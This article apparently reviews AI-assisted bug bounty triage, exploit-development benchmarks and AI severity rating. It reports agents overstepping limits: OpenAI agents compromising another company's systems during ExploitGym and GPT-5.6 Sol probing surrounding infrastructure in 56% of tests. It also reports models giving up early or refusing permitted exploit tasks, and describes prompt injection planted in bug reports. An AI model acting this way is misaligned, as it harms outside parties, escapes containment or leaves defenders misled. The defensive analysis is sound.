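A model tuned to match past decisions will also learn their mistakes, so its agreement with them doesn't show that it is right. Elastic says the reporter's framing is the biggest single source of incorrect triage by people as well as by AI, so some past decisions were presumably wrong. *From Reviewers' Lens* also compared similar reports with different outcomes and suggests that a reporter's reputation may influence the verdict. If engineers used to dismiss a certain kind of flaw too readily, the low acceptance rate will make the model require more evidence for it.

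Tests on small samples missed some failures. When Elastic ran the system on its full history of 3,317 reports, it wrongly accepted more reports of injection flaws (where a program treats an attacker's input as commands) than the sample had suggested. It was also too quick to reject reports of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own code to run in another user's browser. A category that makes up 3% of reports contributes about nine to a sample of 300, which is too few to estimate an error rate reliably. Access control, where the answer depends on who should be allowed to do what, remained the hardest category.

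Elastic then improved the rules further using the full history. It doesn't say that it excluded the 764 test reports from that work, so the 85% may be somewhat too high. The system had been handling live reports for several weeks when Elastic published its account, and the company has promised figures from that use once it has enough cases.

The cost comparison is favourable even with these doubts. A typical report costs about $2 to process, while a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on one. At that pace, 1,390 reports would take 695 to 1,390 hours. But the $2 covers only the machine's processing, and an engineer still has to read the result. Elastic aims for a decision "in minutes" but gives no measured time.

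Elastic also writes that the agent handles most of the volume while the ambiguous 15% of cases go straight to people. But the system can't identify that 15% in advance. It can hold reports on which its two reviews differ, but whether its verdict matches the engineer's is clear only after the engineer has decided. Elastic also has a commercial interest, since it sells Elastic Workflows, which runs the whole process, and built the system partly to try that product out.

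### How independent is the second check?

Suppose each of two reviews wrongly dismisses 10% of valid reports. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will dismiss the same valid report only 1% of the time. If their mistakes have the same cause, they could both dismiss it 10% of the time, and the second review would add nothing. Elastic's reviews use the same family of models, the same report and the same product rules. In testing, the second review caught errors in roughly 15% of cases, but that figure excludes errors that both reviews made.

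Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied a similar problem. They asked language models whether short C and C++ functions were vulnerable and gave them notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They used 916 functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. Some notes were true, while others were false assurances that a missing check existed or false alarms that an existing check was missing. A model could have detected the false notes by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so any difference in the verdicts came from the falsehood rather than the presence of notes.

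The models were more likely to verify an alarm about the code than an assurance that it was safe. A DeepSeek model caught 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. Contrary to what was intended, it correctly cleared more of the repaired functions with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%), apparently because the alarm led it to look for the check, which it then found. In its answers, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

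Raw accuracy can hide this effect, because a model that calls almost everything vulnerable has little room to be pushed further. Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards what the note claimed, again compared with true notes. They fixed this measure before testing seven more models. On average, false assurances made a "safe" verdict 11 percentage points more common, while false alarms made a "vulnerable" verdict 6 points less common. The gap between the two effects was 16 points after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 24, and appeared in six of the seven models.

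When asked directly to check each claim, the DeepSeek model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the main problem was that it didn't check claims without being asked, although refuting every false claim about a function was still harder when the claims were assurances.

Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy on the vulnerable functions by 18 points in the first experiment, but by only 8 in a repeat on new functions, which was too little to rule out chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note didn't help either. If Elastic tuned and tested its rules on the same reports, they could work less well on new ones, as the rewording did.

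Checking the claims separately worked better. One call to the model compared each claim with the code, and the next call judged the function with the refuted claims marked as false. In a test planned in advance on 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. An Alibaba model gained 6 points, which could have been chance.

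A second review is therefore most at risk when the first analysis says there is nothing to worry about. If the first analysis of the Folio report says that line 40 strips the dots from the file name, a reviewing model may accept that without checking. Elastic has its reviewer score the report first, which should reduce anchoring. But when Liu and Gao had a model commit to a verdict before seeing the notes, its accuracy rose by only 5 points in cases where the notes gave false assurances. A separate call that checks whether line 40 strips the dots would be a stronger safeguard.

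The comparison with Elastic is loose. Liu and Gao studied functions in isolation and created the false notes themselves, and none of the models whose verdicts they tested came from Anthropic. Their result also seems to conflict with the finding that models accept invalid bug reports too readily, since a bug report is a kind of alarm. The results probably differ because a model can check an alarm about a short function by reading the function, whereas a bug report often depends on rules the model has never seen.

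Splunk, which makes software for analysing computer logs, goes further in separating its reviewers. Nitu's *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes a system in which two AI reviewers examine the code independently, with different models where possible. The system compares their findings only after both have finished. It needs positive proof, not just a lack of evidence, before it calls a report a duplicate or a false positive. If the proof is complete, it automatically posts a verdict to Splunk's internal ticket, and a person can change it later. Nitu says the system was up to 20 times faster than manual triage in his tests. He gives no error rate, and he is dismissive of people who ask for "99% confidence" without saying what the number would measure.

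### Reports written to manipulate the model

Anyone can send a report to a public bug bounty programme, and the text goes straight into the triage model. A dishonest reporter can include instructions meant for the model, for example to raise the severity or reveal internal information. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its system, because it requires no special access.

Nitu treats the report as "untrusted evidence, never an instruction", so a report can't relax the requirements for proof or authorise an action. This is the right principle, but if it exists only as an instruction to the model, it depends on the model following it while reading text designed to make the model do something else.

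Elastic therefore limits what the model can do even if the manipulation succeeds. Claude can only write its results to a storage area. An ordinary program collects them and posts them as an internal comment for the engineers. That program holds the key to Elastic's HackerOne account, and the model never has access to that key. A manipulated model therefore can't write to the reporter, approve a payment or open a ticket with the product team.

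It can still write a misleading recommendation. The second review offers some protection, but it reads the same report, including the hostile text. If both reviews go wrong, the engineer is the remaining safeguard.

The reporter's steps may also contain harmful code, so Elastic runs them on a different virtual machine from the one that analyses reports. The test environment has no internet access and little memory, and the steps must finish within five minutes. The machine shuts itself down after 30 minutes. If the code breaks out of the test environment, it reaches a temporary machine with few useful credentials.

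A patient attacker might send many reports to shift which ones the model classifies as valid. At present that can't work at Elastic, because each run starts from the same fixed rules and the system doesn't learn from the reports it handles. But Elastic plans to feed engineers' decisions back into the system, which would let reporters influence it indirectly. Splunk's approach would limit that influence, because people there review each lesson before adding it to the rules.

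### Requiring a working proof of concept

A programme can also make the reporter do the first check. In May 2026 GitHub began to require a working proof of concept that shows real harm, and it treats a report that only says what a flaw "could lead to" as incomplete. Reporters may use AI but must validate its output before submitting. This puts the work on the person who knows the finding best and should stop people from forwarding scanner output they haven't read.

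GitHub also published its position on what its product should allow, because a proof of concept doesn't settle that. GitHub generally doesn't count an attack as a vulnerability in its service if it works only because a user chose to download and trust a malicious project. Even a report with a working demonstration of such an attack could be rejected.

The rule also burdens good researchers. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates from a sample of public security advisories that roughly half included no proof that the flaw was exploitable. Some publishers may have had proof and kept it private for safety, but a strict rule would probably still have delayed or excluded some of those real vulnerabilities. A researcher might understand from the code why a flaw is dangerous but need days to build a reliable demonstration, for instance if the flaw appears only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment.

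Shubham Shah, a well-known researcher who co-founded the security company Assetnote, says in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* that legitimate reports now wait much longer for a response. He can't see himself continuing to send high-quality research to programmes that fail to distinguish him from someone with no credibility. A proof requirement that applies equally to everyone doesn't make that distinction. If researchers like him leave, a programme loses some of its best reports along with the bad ones.

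GitHub (2026) acknowledged in July that the requirement hadn't stopped the queue from growing. It then added measures based on a researcher's record. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026), researchers with one confirmed critical finding, or seven of low severity, can join a private programme with higher payments and faster responses. Newcomers can make up to four submissions while they establish a record. These measures answer much of Shah's complaint, but do little for a newcomer who has found a real flaw and can't yet demonstrate it.

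## Judging whether a flaw can be exploited

### Five questions about one flaw

A proof of concept often does no more than crash a program. Whether an attacker could do real harm depends on several other facts, which need different kinds of evidence.

For example, Folio uses a library written in C to make small previews of the images that clients upload. In a new finding, an AI scanner reports that a malformed image makes the library write outside its memory. To judge the finding, a reviewer needs answers to the five questions below. An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to do harm, and a sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can touch.

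| Question | In Folio | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker reach the code? | Do clients' images get to the library, and has this organisation switched previews on? | The code, and the settings of the installed copy |
| Can they trigger the flaw? | Does some image cause the bad write? | A test run with a sanitizer |
| Can they control the result? | Can they make Folio run their commands rather than just crash? | An attempt to build a working exploit |
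| Do other defences stop them? | Does the preview program run in a sandbox, away from the documents? | The same attempt on a copy set up like the real one |
| Do they gain anything new? | Could the person uploading the image already do the same thing by permitted means? | The threat model |

A machine needs only a copy of Folio to test whether an attacker can trigger the flaw and control the result. To test whether the attacker can reach the flaw and get past the defences, it also needs details of how the organisation set Folio up. No test can show whether the attacker gains anything until someone has decided what each kind of user may do. Most of the bugs reported to curl as vulnerabilities in November would have gained an attacker nothing.

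A "no" to any of the questions rules out this attack, but some answers are more likely to change than others. If previews are off today, an administrator may switch them on next month. A reviewer who closes the finding should therefore record which answer they relied on.

Elastic calls exploitability the most important stage of its triage. Its system assesses who would attack, what they would gain and whether the attack needs a non-default configuration. It then labels the finding exploitable, constrained (a real bug limited by its prerequisites) or theoretical. The three questions are about people and installations rather than memory or code. The system has the most trouble with them, since its disagreements with engineers tend to involve cases that depend on how a customer deployed the product.

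Whether attackers will bother to use a flaw is a separate forecast, which matters when a team decides what to fix first.

### Triggering a flaw is easier than controlling it

AI systems are much better at triggering flaws than at turning them into attacks. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured the difference on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It splits exploitation into 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running the attacker's own code, and a program checks each one. V8's usual defences stay on during the tests.

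*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Only Claude Mythos Preview could reliably escape V8's sandbox, and it ran its own code for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model ran its own code on the same harness, though one did so twice on its developer's harness. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, but the benchmark's creators verified the results.

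A model's record at finding flaws doesn't predict its record at exploiting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an internal test in which a model gets an entry point into an open-source program, with no hint of where a flaw might be. It has to find one and exploit it as far as it can. Three models found a memory error about equally often but differed by a factor of four in how often they took full control:

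| Model | Trials in which it found a memory error | Targets it took full control of |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

Even the best model took full control at only about 2% of the test's roughly 830 entry points. A buyer learns almost nothing from a scanner's detection record about whether to believe its exploitability verdicts.

Attackers often start from a patch, which shows them where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked them to attack the unpatched version. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for 8, while Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and exploited 2. A team that treated each of Opus 4.8's 11 crashes as proof of exploitability would have had working exploits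 from it to support that judgement for only 2.

### Anthropic's Firefox test

In a different Firefox experiment, Anthropic took 50 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 and gave each model five attempts to exploit each flaw, for a total of 250 trials per model. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview ran its own code in 181 trials (72.4%) and gained partial control in another 29. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two trials (under 1%).

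Every trial started from a crash that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the model didn't have to work out how to reach or trigger a flaw. Anthropic had also removed the browser's sandbox and other protections. The 72.4% therefore mostly measures whether the model could control what happened once the flaw was triggered. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and nobody has independently repeated it.

The model could also choose which crash to develop, even though each trial pointed it to a particular one. According to *Section 3*, an online rendering of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's April system card, nearly all successes used the same two bugs. Without those two, the share of trials that ended in full code execution fell to 4.4%.

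Two good bugs are enough for an attacker, so the 72.4% is a fair warning about what the model can do to an unprotected engine. An analyst usually must judge one particular flaw and can't swap it for an easier one, so the 4.4% is closer to the analyst's situation.

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported success rates of 98.0% for Mythos 5.1 (245 of 250 trials), 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. It gives no figures for these models with the easiest bugs excluded, so they may be exploiting more of the 50 flaws or the same few more reliably. Opus 5 got at least partial control in 87.2% of trials, so in about a third of all trials it got partial control but didn't succeed.

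### With the defences back on

The largest test comes mainly from universities. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, collected 898 known flaws from open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each agent got an input that triggers the flaw and had two hours to turn it into unauthorised code execution. Standard defences were off. The researchers then repeated the successful cases with the defences on:

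| Model | Exploited, defences off | Still exploited, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four other models, added together | 38 | 0 |

Defences that most computers already have stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. If Folio's maintainers exploit the image flaw on a stripped-down copy, they learn that an attacker could control the result, but not what would happen on the clinic's server.

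Newer models score higher on *ExploitGym*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solves 42.4% of it and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, in a table reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 17%, but the time limits and the exact set of flaws may differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Another drawback of testing on known flaws is that a model may have read about them in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, and that OpenAI, worried about this problem, then built a fresh set of 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on the fresh set and Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze. Sol had scored 78.5% on the original. Some of that drop could come from harder flaws or different scoring, but a team should still give more weight to results from recent flaws.

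Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* independently tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither solved any challenge in the top category. Automatic exploitation is improving fast but still fails on most of the harder systems, so a team that relies on it will see many failed attempts and needs to know how to interpret them.

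### What a failed attempt shows

A working exploit shows that an attacker can exploit the system it ran on, as configured at the time. Someone still has to check that the exploit used the flaw under review. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview gained unauthorised code execution on 226 targets, but on 69 of them it used a different flaw from the one it had been assigned. In those cases, a reviewer who looked only at the outcome would blame the wrong flaw and leave the one that was exploited unfixed.

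AI seems able to do this check. Wang and colleagues had two AI judges read records of successful attacks and compared their verdicts with those of human experts in 58 cases. One judge agreed with the experts in all 58 and the other in 56.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) set agents tasks that each require one specific kind of control over a Linux or Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They ran GPT-5.4 through the whole set five extra times, giving it a proof of concept to start from. It solved an average of 41% of the 25 Linux tasks per run, but solved 21 of them at least once. On average, a single run therefore missed about half of the tasks the agent was able to solve.

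Suppose an analyst thinks a flaw has an even chance of being exploitable, and the agent succeeds half the time on flaws that are. One failure then lowers the probability from 50% to 33%. In general, if *p* is the probability beforehand, *s* the agent's success rate on exploitable flaws and *n* the number of failures in a row, then

probability that the flaw is exploitable after all = *p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ / (*p*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*).

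The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but five attempts by one model tend to miss the same things, so the 3% it gives after five failures doesn't justify closing the finding.

The Linux kernel results suggest that trying a different model is more useful than trying the same one again. GPT-5.4 failed all five times on 4 of the 25 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, with the same kind of help, failed on only 2 of the 25 in its single run, so it must have solved at least 2 of the 4 that GPT-5.4 never solved.

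Starting with a proof of concept also helps the agent. Without one, Opus 4.6 solved 14 Linux tasks instead of 23, and 1 of the 20 Windows tasks instead of 8. An agent's failure when given only a description of the flaw is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with a working trigger would fail.

Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the flaw:

- **They run out of time.** Mythos Preview was still adding successes in *ExploitGym* well after two hours, with no clear plateau when the researchers stopped it at six.
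- **They give up.** Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had judged the flaw non-exploitable. Opus 4.7 spent 14 minutes per task on average and solved 7, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and solved 15.
- **They refuse, or a filter stops them.** GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, so an analyst with an ordinary account could mistake a blocked request for a safe program.

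Across all their runs, the agents exploited 239 of the 898 flaws. Nobody knows how many of the other 659 are impossible to exploit and how many were just too hard for these agents, because not every flaw has a reference exploit.

People's judgements that a flaw is hard to exploit can go out of date in the same way. Xiao and colleagues also tested 21 Windows kernel flaws, 14 of which Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and took full control of the machine through one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". This doesn't prove the ratings wrong, since most of the 13 may be only crashes and an unlikely event can still happen. But Xiao and colleagues say Microsoft calibrated its ratings to human researchers, and the model built eight complete attacks across the 21 flaws at about $2,000 each. At that price, "too much work for an attacker"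 is a poor reason to close a finding.

Before closing a finding, a team needs a positive reason to believe the flaw can't be exploited, which Nitu's system at Splunk also requires. For the Folio image flaw, evidence that the museum's copy never passes uploads to the library would be enough for the museum, but ten failed attempts to exploit the flaw would not.

### Who decides what an attacker gains

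One view is that if automatic exploitation keeps improving, it will entirely replace analysts' judgement of whether a flaw can be exploited. Wang and colleagues expect defenders to use it to work out which flaws are dangerous, and the price is already low. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt in their test. If a machine can try the attack overnight for that price, an analyst's opinion about whether it would work has little value.

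An agent told to break into a target may also attack other systems. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents compromised another company's systems while running *ExploitGym*. In a later simulation based on the hardest tasks, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Isolation and monitoring can reduce this danger, so the method is still usable but takes more work.

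The opposing view is that the remaining question is about threat models and only the product team can answer it. Nitu argues that "you cannot buy product judgment by paying for a better model," because a stronger model still lacks information about the product's boundaries and supported configurations.

A real flaw that only administrators can reach tests both views. Suppose a Folio settings page lets an administrator run any command on the server. An agent with an administrator's account builds an exploit that works with every defence switched on. The agent has reached the code, triggered the flaw and controlled the result.

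At the museum, Folio's administrator also installed the server and knows its master password, so the exploit gives her no access she doesn't already have. If a hosting company ran one Folio server for thirty clinics, each with its own administrator, the same exploit would let any of the thirty administrators read every other clinic's laboratory results. The AI's report would be identical in both cases, and more skill at exploitation wouldn't help it distinguish them.

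The difference between them is whether Folio's makers meant to keep administrators out of the server. If administrators are trusted with the whole machine under their threat model, the settings page is working as designed and the hosting company has deployed Folio in a way its makers don't support. But if they advertise Folio for shared hosting, the page is a serious vulnerability. Real projects face the same problem. The maintainers of Temporal and MinIO, for instance, lowered a model's ratings because the attacker needed privileged credentials to begin with.

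High benchmark scores don't show that an AI can judge what counts as a gain for an attacker. *ExploitGym* defined what each agent was allowed to do and put a secret outside those limits, so people had settled what counted as a gain before any agent started. Even a perfect score would show only that an agent can cross a boundary people have drawn.

So the administrator case favours the second view, but it also shows a weakness in it. "Only an administrator can reach this page" is a factual claim, and the product team may be wrong about it. An attacker might combine the settings page with another flaw that turns an ordinary client into an administrator. Agents do find other routes when the assigned one is hard. In *ExploitGym*, 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 successful attacks used a flaw other than the one it was given. If an agent starts with a client's account and ends up running commands through the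 settings page, the finding is a vulnerability whatever the makers think about administrators. Failing to find such a route proves little, for the reasons above.

The product team also has an interest in the answer, because every vulnerability it accepts means work and some embarrassment. After a report arrives, the team may be tempted to declare that administrators were always trusted. A threat model it published before the report is much better evidence than one it writes in reply.

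A written threat model also lets machines do more of the review, because they can test whether an attacker gains anything, at least for the rules that somebody has written down. If Folio's makers state that one clinic's administrator must never see another clinic's files, a tester can put a secret in the second clinic's folder, give an agent the first administrator's account and see whether the agent retrieves the secret.

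Elastic's experience suggests that teams discover many of these rules only when an AI system gets a case wrong. Its system at first failed to distinguish two kinds of report about Kibana, an Elastic product. Reports that a user can exceed the limits of their role are valid findings, but reports that an administrator can access something administrators are already authorised to access are not. Elastic's team had to notice the mistake and write a rule to correct it.

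## How AI systems rate severity

Once a team knows that an attacker can exploit a flaw, it has to decide how bad the result would be. NVD's staff used to rate severity for nearly every published vulnerability. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) reports that since 15 April 2026 the staff have given priority to flaws that attackers already exploit or that affect federal or critical software, and left the rest unscheduled. AI systems could rate the remaining flaws, but they tend to rate flaws too high.

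### How CVSS turns eight answers into a score

The base metrics of CVSS 3.1 are eight questions about a flaw. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, list the possible answers and their weights:

| Metric | Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
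| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Must somebody else do something, such as open a file? | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Does the harm reach something under a different security authority? | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
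| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How far can the attacker read data, change it, or stop the system working? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 for each |

If Scope is unchanged, the score follows from three lines of arithmetic:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

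A flaw with no impact scores 0. One High effect adds 3.6 points, a second adds 1.6 and a third adds 0.7. If Scope changes, the impact formula is steeper, the weights for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50, and the total is 8% higher.

Suppose a server program has a flaw that an attacker can easily exploit over the network without any help from a victim.

| What the rater knows | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
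|---|---|---|---|
| No account needed; the attacker can read, change and delete everything | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 (Critical) |
| The attacker needs an administrator's account | 1.23 | 5.87 | 7.2 (High) |
| The attacker needs that account and can only read data | 1.23 | 3.60 | 4.9 (Medium) |

The faulty line of code could be identical in all three rows. The difference between 9.8 and 4.9 comes from who can reach that line and what the program lets them do next.

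Version 4.0 of CVSS drops Scope and has separate questions about harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. It also adds a question about conditions the target must meet, and replaces the formula with a table of scores that experts ranked. The same facts can therefore produce quite different numbers. The security company Intruder lists a real flaw whose answers match the last row above. It scores 4.9 under version 3.1 and 6.9 under version 4.0. Both scores are Medium, but a team that sorts its findings by number shouldn't mix the two versions.

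### Eight models and 240 reports

The most detailed test of AI severity ratings on real reports is *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, October 2026). It used 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, for which the vendor and the reporter had agreed on an answer to each CVSS question. It tested eight models on these reports, with and without a worked example and with and without instructions to reason step by step. This made 30 combinations of model and prompt rather than 32, because one model always reasons step by step.

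The best combinations gave 119 of the 240 reports the right severity level (49.58%). Answering "Medium" every time would have got 94 right (39.17%), and an older classifier based on word frequencies got 42.92%. With 240 reports, each figure is uncertain by about six percentage points, so the advantage over the older classifier could be mostly luck.

Every combination scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and the worst did so for 91%. One combination's errors were close to balanced, since it scored 47.9% of the reports too low and therefore at most 52.1% of them too high. But when the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports.

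The main test used models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and several small models that a company could run on its own computers. Feng and colleagues argue that newer models wouldn't change the results much, because accuracy didn't rise steadily with capability among the eight tested. That is weak evidence about models from late 2026, and the accuracy figures are probably out of date. Some of the agreed ratings may also be too high, because the reporters who negotiated them usually earn more for severe flaws. If so, the models overrated severity even more than the figures indicate.

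### Three ways to read too much into a report

To find out why the models rated reports too high, Feng and colleagues read the models' reasoning on four reports in depth. They describe three mistakes. Applied to the "../" flaw in Folio, where a client with an account can read files on the server, each mistake is enough to turn a Medium into a High:

| The rater's reading of the Folio report | Score under CVSS 3.1 |
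|---|---|
| Correct: a client can read files | 6.5 (Medium) |
| Counts a later attack as part of this one: the client finds the database password and then changes and deletes data | 8.8 (High) |
| Treats serious harm as a change of Scope | 7.7 (High) |
| Fills a gap with the worst case: the report doesn't mention a login, so anyone can do it | 7.5 (High) |
| Makes all three mistakes | 10.0 (Critical) |

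For one of the four reports, the models counted possible harm as actual harm. The report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and the reporter added that an attacker could, for instance, plant a login key. The agreed rating was no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself disclosed nothing. Every model that produced a usable answer rated the confidentiality loss as High.

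The models' ratings had some basis, since somebody who plants a login key can read the files afterwards. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Claude Mythos Preview combine low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits. The difficulty is deciding how far to follow such a chain. If a rater follows every chain to its end, nearly every flaw becomes Critical. But if the rater counts only what the proof of concept did, a flaw that lets an attacker run any command may get a low score because the demonstration just created an empty file. Feng and colleagues would rate the ability the attacker has right after using the flaw, but they admit that CVSS doesn't define that point.

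**Models mistook serious harm for a change of Scope.** The CVSS 3.0 specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that exposes all of a computer's system files. Scope is unchanged because Word and the files it can open are under the same authority. All eight models rated Scope as changed. A newer model rated it correctly, but it may have memorized the example, which appears word for word in the specification.

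The models often described a report as incomplete and then rated it higher, filling in the worst case for the missing facts. People do this too. Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported a vulnerability from 2022 and rated it as needing local access. An analyst chose "Network" instead, and NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Talos as of 01/08/2026* (2026) gives lack of information as the reason. A model that fills in the worst case may be following a common practice, but its ratings still differ from those of vendors, who often know the missing fact.

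Four reports are too few to show how often each mistake occurs, and Feng and colleagues chose one of the four because it was the only report with a severity of None. The explanation fits the wider results, but nobody has counted the causes across all 240 reports.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, was also tested on four reports. One described an account page that let a user change the e-mail address without entering a password. Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. A separate model instance then rewrote the report to put the demonstrated effect and the claimed consequences in separate fields, and Opus 5.5 scored that version 4.2. An earlier rewrite, which stated that the reporter claimed no takeover, had received a 2.4. The difference in wording between the two rewrites therefore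 changed the score by almost two points, although the flaw was the same. The published scores don't establish which rating was right, because NVD gave the flaw 3.5 and Huntr gave it 8.1.

### Why Low is the hardest rating to reach

Much of the trouble with Low reports comes from the CVSS formula. Suppose anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw without an account or a victim's help, and the only effect is a small leak of unimportant data. CVSS 3.1 scores it 5.3, which is Medium. If the attacker needs an ordinary account, the score is 4.3, still Medium. It drops to 2.7, which is Low, only if the attacker needs an administrator's account. If the effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability is High, the flaw can't score Low unless the attacker needs physical access to the device.

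To justify a Low, a rater needs reason to believe both that the attacker can do only minor harm and that something restricts the attack. One plausible route to serious harm is enough for a High, but a rater must rule out every route to more than minor harm before choosing Low. Reports rarely contain the evidence for this, because reporters have no reason to look for it and a failed attempt to do more harm proves little. A model that assumes the more severe answer whenever it is in doubt will almost never rate an issue Low, even if each assumption looks reasonable.

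### Ratings from short descriptions

Bug bounty reports are written to persuade, so plainer text might give better ratings. Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six models only the short descriptions from more than 31,000 CVE records and asked for the answers to the eight questions, without an overall score. GPT-5 did best overall. The right-hand column shows how often the most common answer would have been correct:

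| Metric | GPT-5 correct | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| Attack Vector | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Privileges Required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| User Interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |

These results look much better than 49.58%, but they measure single answers, and one wrong answer can change the severity level. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-5 averaged about 79% in this study. If its mistakes were unrelated, it would get all eight answers right for only 15% of records. Mistakes cluster on the difficult records, so the true share is probably higher. A small model that Dixit and colleagues trained for the task got 87.5% of the answers right in a sample of 2,000 records. It got all eight right for 48% of the records, compared with the 34% expected if its mistakes were unrelated.

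Even with plain descriptions, the models still made errors that raised the score. They tended to answer "Network" for attacks that need local access, and "None" for user interaction when a victim has to do something. They also favoured the more common answer, which for these metrics is the more severe one, so a model can overrate a flaw even when nobody has tried to persuade it. On Scope, the models leaned towards "Unchanged", which lowers the score. Feng and colleagues found the opposite. The dramatic language of bug bounty reports may explain the difference, though the two studies also used mostly different models.

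Combining the six models helped only a little, because they tended to misjudge the same records. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame descriptions that leave out necessary facts.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Some errors come from calculating the score rather than from judgement. In the Huntr study, DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama model each chose answers that score 10.0 but reported 9.8. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a score it "remembered" from an official calculator, and the Llama model invented a weight for Scope.

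Small models are much worse at this. Before training, the model that Dixit and colleagues used gave a score that matched its own answers for only 3.4% of the 2,000 records. When ordinary code calculated the score from those same answers, the share of correct severity levels rose from 20.8% to 43.5%. But the average distance from NVD's score also grew, from 1.58 to 2.08 points, because the calculated scores reflected wrong answers that the model's own middling scores had masked.

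A model should therefore answer the eight questions and let a program calculate the score. The calculation takes a few lines of code and never varies, so any remaining error must lie in one of the answers. A reviewer can then check a specific answer, such as the model's assumption that no login is needed, which a "Critical" rating alone would not reveal.

### Four sets of figures on Claude's ratings

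Anthropic's vulnerability programme offers evidence on a newer model, and at first sight the figures contradict each other.

| Comparison | Findings compared | Who rated them again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 198 reports that people had reviewed | Expert contractors | 89% the same, 98% within one level |
| May 2026 | 1,752 findings that Claude had rated High or Critical | Outside firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | 1,094 confirmed as High or Critical |
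| Echo's comparison | 27 published CVEs | Maintainers and independent CVSS raters | 13 the same, 13 overstated, 1 understated |
| November 2026 | 1,868 findings on Anthropic's public ledger | Outside firms | 88% the same, 98% within one level |

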